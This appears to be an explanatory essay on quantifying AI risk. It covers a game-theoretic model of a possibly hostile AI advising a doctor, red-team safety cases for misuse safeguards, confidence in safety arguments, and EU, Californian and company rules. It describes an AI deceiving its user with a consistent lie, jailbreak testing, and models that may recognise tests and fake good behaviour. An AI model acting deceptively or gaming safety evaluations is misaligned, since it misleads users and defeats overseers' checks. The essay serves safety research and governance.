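*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers the best case as well as the worst. Suppose a doctor uses an AI to help decide which patients to treat, and the AI either shares her aims or wants the opposite. She gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. She knows that 40% of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. If she ignores the AI, she treats nobody and gets 0, because treating everyone would give her 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient on average.

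Suppose she gives the AI a patient attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In both the best and the worst case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best case, the AI tells her so, and her payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with her records. She treats the larger group, where nobody needs treatment, and her payoff is −0.6.

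She can limit the damage by giving the AI an attribute that picks out a smaller group. If the group is just under 20% of patients, the AI can still persuade her to treat that group, rightly or wrongly. It cannot persuade her to treat everyone else, because it would have to claim that at least half of them, or more than 40% of all patients, need treatment.

| What the AI learns | Worst case | Best case |
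|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute that picks out just under 20% | about −0.2 | about 0.2 |
| An attribute that picks out 30% | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| An attribute that picks out 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The third row is worse than the fourth in both columns, so giving the AI less information is not always safer. The other three rows are the corners of what Fudenberg and Liang call the efficient frontier, the set of choices where the doctor can't improve one case without worsening the other. Up to 20%, each unit gained in the best case makes the worst case one unit worse. Beyond 20%, each unit gained makes it two units worse. The doctor reaches the values between 20% and 40% by choosing at random between those two attributes.

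If fewer than a third of patients needed treatment, the trade-off would be one for one along the whole frontier. The AI could then never persuade her to treat the larger group, so she could cap the number of wrongly treated patients by choosing how many patients the attribute picks out.

A doctor who cares only about the worst case will never use the AI, which was the original complaint. But she can see from the frontier what she gives up by being that cautious, and she can draw it without a prior over the AI's aims. To choose a point on it, she must decide how much weight to give the worst case. If the weight is below one-third, she should use the 40% attribute; if it is between one-third and one-half, she should use the 20% attribute; and if it is above one-half, she should ignore the AI.

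Fudenberg and Liang suggest that the weight could be the probability that the AI is hostile. That reading is generous to the AI, because the best case assumes both that the AI is honest and that the attribute predicts need perfectly. An honest AI with a useless attribute could not help her at all. The worst case is extreme in the other direction, since it assumes an AI that has full information and goals exactly opposed to hers.

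Many systems would fall between these extremes, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes it using expected values instead. It finds that delegating a particular kind of decision to an imperfectly aligned AI can be rational if the AI is accurate enough or has better options available, but delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment. To use that result, the doctor would have to estimate how far the AI's aims differ from hers, and a hostile AI would have an incentive to make the difference look small.

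## How do safety cases and rules combine the two kinds of claim?

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that these arguments rely on precise designs and known failure modes, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. An AI safety case therefore has to combine worst-case assumptions with measurements and expert judgement.

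Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an example. A hypothetical company has an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The company wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than some threshold T to the expected harm. This is an expected-case claim, but the steps that lead to it are of several kinds:

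| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Only novices could use the assistant to cause this harm | Judgement |
| The test requests resemble those a novice would make | Judgement |
| Testers are at least as skilled, informed and motivated as novices | Worst-case assumption |
| Getting past the safeguards takes a certain time | Measured average, extended beyond the test |
| Novices make a certain number of attempts, with a certain patience, and each success does a certain amount of damage | Judgement |
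| A new attack may defeat the safeguards completely | Worst-case assumption |
| The company will respond within a month | Judgement about its own promise |

### Who attacks, and for how long

A novice here is someone acting alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Restricting the safety case to novices makes the attack set much smaller, since it excludes expert teams and governments. The company's experts have to justify the restriction by arguing that the assistant would not help anyone else enough to matter.

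The red team consists of contractors and members of the public. The company hires contractors for their record of getting past safeguards, and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk. It pays members of the public only when they succeed. Contractors may not own shares in the company or stand to gain much from the release, and those who do much worse than their colleagues lose their place. Testers can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. They may also start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker would need answers in the order the project required.

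These conditions favour the attacker, as a worst-case assumption should. But the safety case requires only that testers be more competent *on average* than novices, so an unusually skilled novice might still beat the safeguards faster than the test suggests.

For each tester, the company plots the hours spent against the number of harmful requests answered, with partial credit for partly useful answers. This curve contains more information than the time to the first universal jailbreak alone. If the system would have banned a tester, the company adds a separate team's estimate of the time a novice would need to get a new account. It then combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

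### From hours to expected harm

An "uplift model" turns these hours into harm. For any version of the assistant,

expected harm per year = a × D × (average of p(t) over novices)

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, and p(t) is the chance of success for a novice willing to spend time t. The uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

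Safeguards reduce p(t) by using up the novice's time. Suppose a novice can use Q answers a day and needs r answers to reach some chance of success. That takes r/Q days with an unprotected assistant and r/Q + E(r) days with a protected one, where E(r) is the time needed to get past the safeguards for all r requests.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that getting past the safeguards takes one day for every day of useful work, so a novice who spends six months does only three months of useful work.

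| Time before giving up | Share of novices | Success, no assistant | Success, unprotected assistant | Success, protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 40% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 3.1% | 0.85% |

The protected assistant raises the average chance of success by 0.71 percentage points, which adds $71 million to the expected harm per year. If T is $100 million, the company may release it. Changing one input at a time gives:

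| Change | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $71 million |
| 20 attempts a year instead of 10 | $142 million |
| 30% of novices persist for a year and 30% for three months | $129 million |
| Safeguards cost three days per day of useful work | about $0 |
| One novice in ten has a universal jailbreak | $94 million |
| Every novice has one | $296 million |

The red team measures only how much time the safeguards add. Surveyed experts estimate the number of attempts and the damage per success, and the calculated added harm is proportional to both. If the experts guess ten attempts and the true number is 100, the added harm is $710 million, and red-teaming will not reveal the mistake.

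The last two rows differ because jailbreaks spread. The model treats attempts as independent, but one novice who posts a universal jailbreak online can change everyone's chances of success at once.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a company can err on the side of caution in each. Doing so for every input would give an upper limit on expected harm, but not on the harm that actually occurs. In the example, there is about an 8% chance of at least one success in a year, and a single success costs $1 billion. Combining many cautious assumptions may also lead the company to restrict an assistant that is safe enough.

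### When the safeguards fail

The company keeps testing after release, and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold T. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices needed time to exploit the jailbreak.

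This simulation assumes the worst about the safeguards but not about the attackers, since it assumes that news of the jailbreak brings no extra attempts. The month starts only when the company notices the problem. With these figures, the company has about two months to notice it, which may not be enough if novices share the jailbreak privately. If an attacker could cause the harm within days, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

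The case also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A company making this argument now would need newer evidence, since models can often tell when they are being tested.

### Declaring assumptions and doubting them

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and the developer would publish them unless doing so would help attackers. For existing models, the main assumptions are that evaluators have thought of every important route to harm, that a model failing the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the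 model's full abilities. For future models, developers also assume that warning signs will appear early enough for them to stop.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about existing models when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators can study what human attackers know. They see no current way to justify several of these assumptions when the danger is an AI system acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no person has considered.

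They also propose stopping development if a developer's justifications are inadequate. Applied strictly, this would probably stop work on the most advanced models, since by their own account many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified. A regulator could require the list of assumptions without requiring the halt. An outsider could then challenge the figure of ten attempts a year instead of arguing about whether the assistant is "safe".

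Someone also has to decide how far to trust the whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this confidence from a probability inside a claim. For example, a safety case might claim that the chance of a billion-dollar attack this year is at most 8%, and a reader might be 95% confident that the argument for this claim is correct.

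A small chance that the company's argument is wrong can add more to the expected harm than the company's own estimate does. Suppose the argument for the $71 million estimate is 95% likely to be right, and that if it is wrong, the added harm averages $2 billion a year. The expected added harm is then 0.95 × $71 million + 0.05 × $2 billion, or about $167 million a year, which is well above T.

Even 95% confidence is hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case about hacking. That part argues that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. It has seven components, and all must hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, multiplying the seven figures gives only 70% for the conclusion.

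Multiplying the confidence in each component assumes that the doubts are independent, which is unlikely when the same team and budget support several components. Adding the doubts gives a lower limit on confidence however they are related. Seven doubts of 5% add up to 35%, so confidence is at least 65%. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of this method too, but the lower limit doesn't require it. If all the doubts had a single common cause, confidence could be as high as 95%.

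Either method penalises a developer for being thorough. If she splits one vague step into five explicit steps, each slightly uncertain, her total confidence may fall even though the argument has improved. A developer who declares every assumption could therefore look less trustworthy than one who hides them. Barrett and colleagues conclude that quantifying confidence is difficult but that trying to do so can improve a safety case, and they recommend having outsiders look for flaws. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

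### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code is optional, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The *Overview* gives 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement was due to begin.

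A developer that follows the Code estimates the probability and severity of each serious risk, though the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". It also decides what level of risk is acceptable and adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests or for attackers who get past the safeguards. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. In the uplift example, the company has a margin of $29 million, which is enough if one novice in ten has a universal jailbreak but not if the number of attempts doubles.

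The Code is more specific about people who might steal a model than about people who might jailbreak it. The developer must protect the model from theft by, among others, outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Safeguards against jailbreaks need only be "sufficiently robust", and the developer works out which attackers its tests should match. The Code lists quantitative safety guarantees as one possible safeguard but does not require them.

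The developer must also describe foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. The EU's AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. The developer publishes a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

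*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition contains no probability. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, but they choose their own thresholds. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that presented a failed search for jailbreaks as a guarantee could therefore be taking a legal risk.

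Californians can read summaries of the risk assessments for each new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

Companies' own policies have tended to set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how much harm it may cause. Under the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies that Barnett and Thiergart described in 2024, a model that succeeds at certain test tasks triggers further precautions or a pause. Some triggers, such as Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, can depend on forecasts. METR's (2025) template for company policies draws mainly on the EU Code and includes safety margins. Beyond what the law requires,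 each company decides who sees its evidence, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access.

Six American companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety in the White House accord of 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The commitments centre on internal controls and independent audits. In early December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Auditors may therefore start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

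| Source of the rule | What it requires | Who may see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | An estimate, a margin of no fixed size, and a process | AI Office: nearly everything; public: a summary where necessary |
| SB 53 | A process, with thresholds the developer chooses | Public: redacted summaries; state office: confidential summaries on internal use |
| Company policies | Thresholds for ability, and a process | Whoever the company chooses, beyond what the law requires |
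| White House accord | A process of controls, audits and board reviews | Auditors; access for others unclear |

None of the four requires a proved bound on worst-case risk. A developer could follow them all and still leave outsiders unsure which attacks its safeguards can withstand.

### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a company announces: "Testers attacked our assistant for 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, so it is safe from misuse by hackers." The hours came from 300 people who each spent ten hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden requests. With the same evidence, the company could have written:

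| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Attack set | One person with no professional hacking experience uses version 4.1 of the assistant through our website and tries to get usable answers to all eight requests on a secret list. |
| Attacker's budget | Ten hours, $500, and any tool or jailbreak that was public on 1 December 2026. |
| Probability | None of 300 testers succeeded. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such attackers who would succeed is 1%. |
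| Assumptions | The testers worked independently and were at least as able and motivated as real attackers. The eight requests are no harder to get answered than those a real attacker would need. The grader missed no successes, and the assistant behaved as it does in ordinary use. |
| Private evidence | An outside evaluator has read the requests, every transcript and the results of two earlier rounds. A tester succeeded in one of those rounds, so we changed the filter and tested it again with new people. The public has not seen this material. |
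| Expiry date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if we change the model or the filter, or if anyone publishes a jailbreak that works. |

An expert who breaks the assistant after three weeks does not refute this claim, because her method is outside the attack set. If she publishes the method, though, the claim no longer holds.

The new wording also lets a reader judge whether the protection is good enough. The 1% is an average over attackers, so some might succeed every time. If the true rate is 1% and 100 such people attack the assistant, at least one will probably succeed. That may be tolerable if a success means a stolen password, but not if it means a regional power cut.
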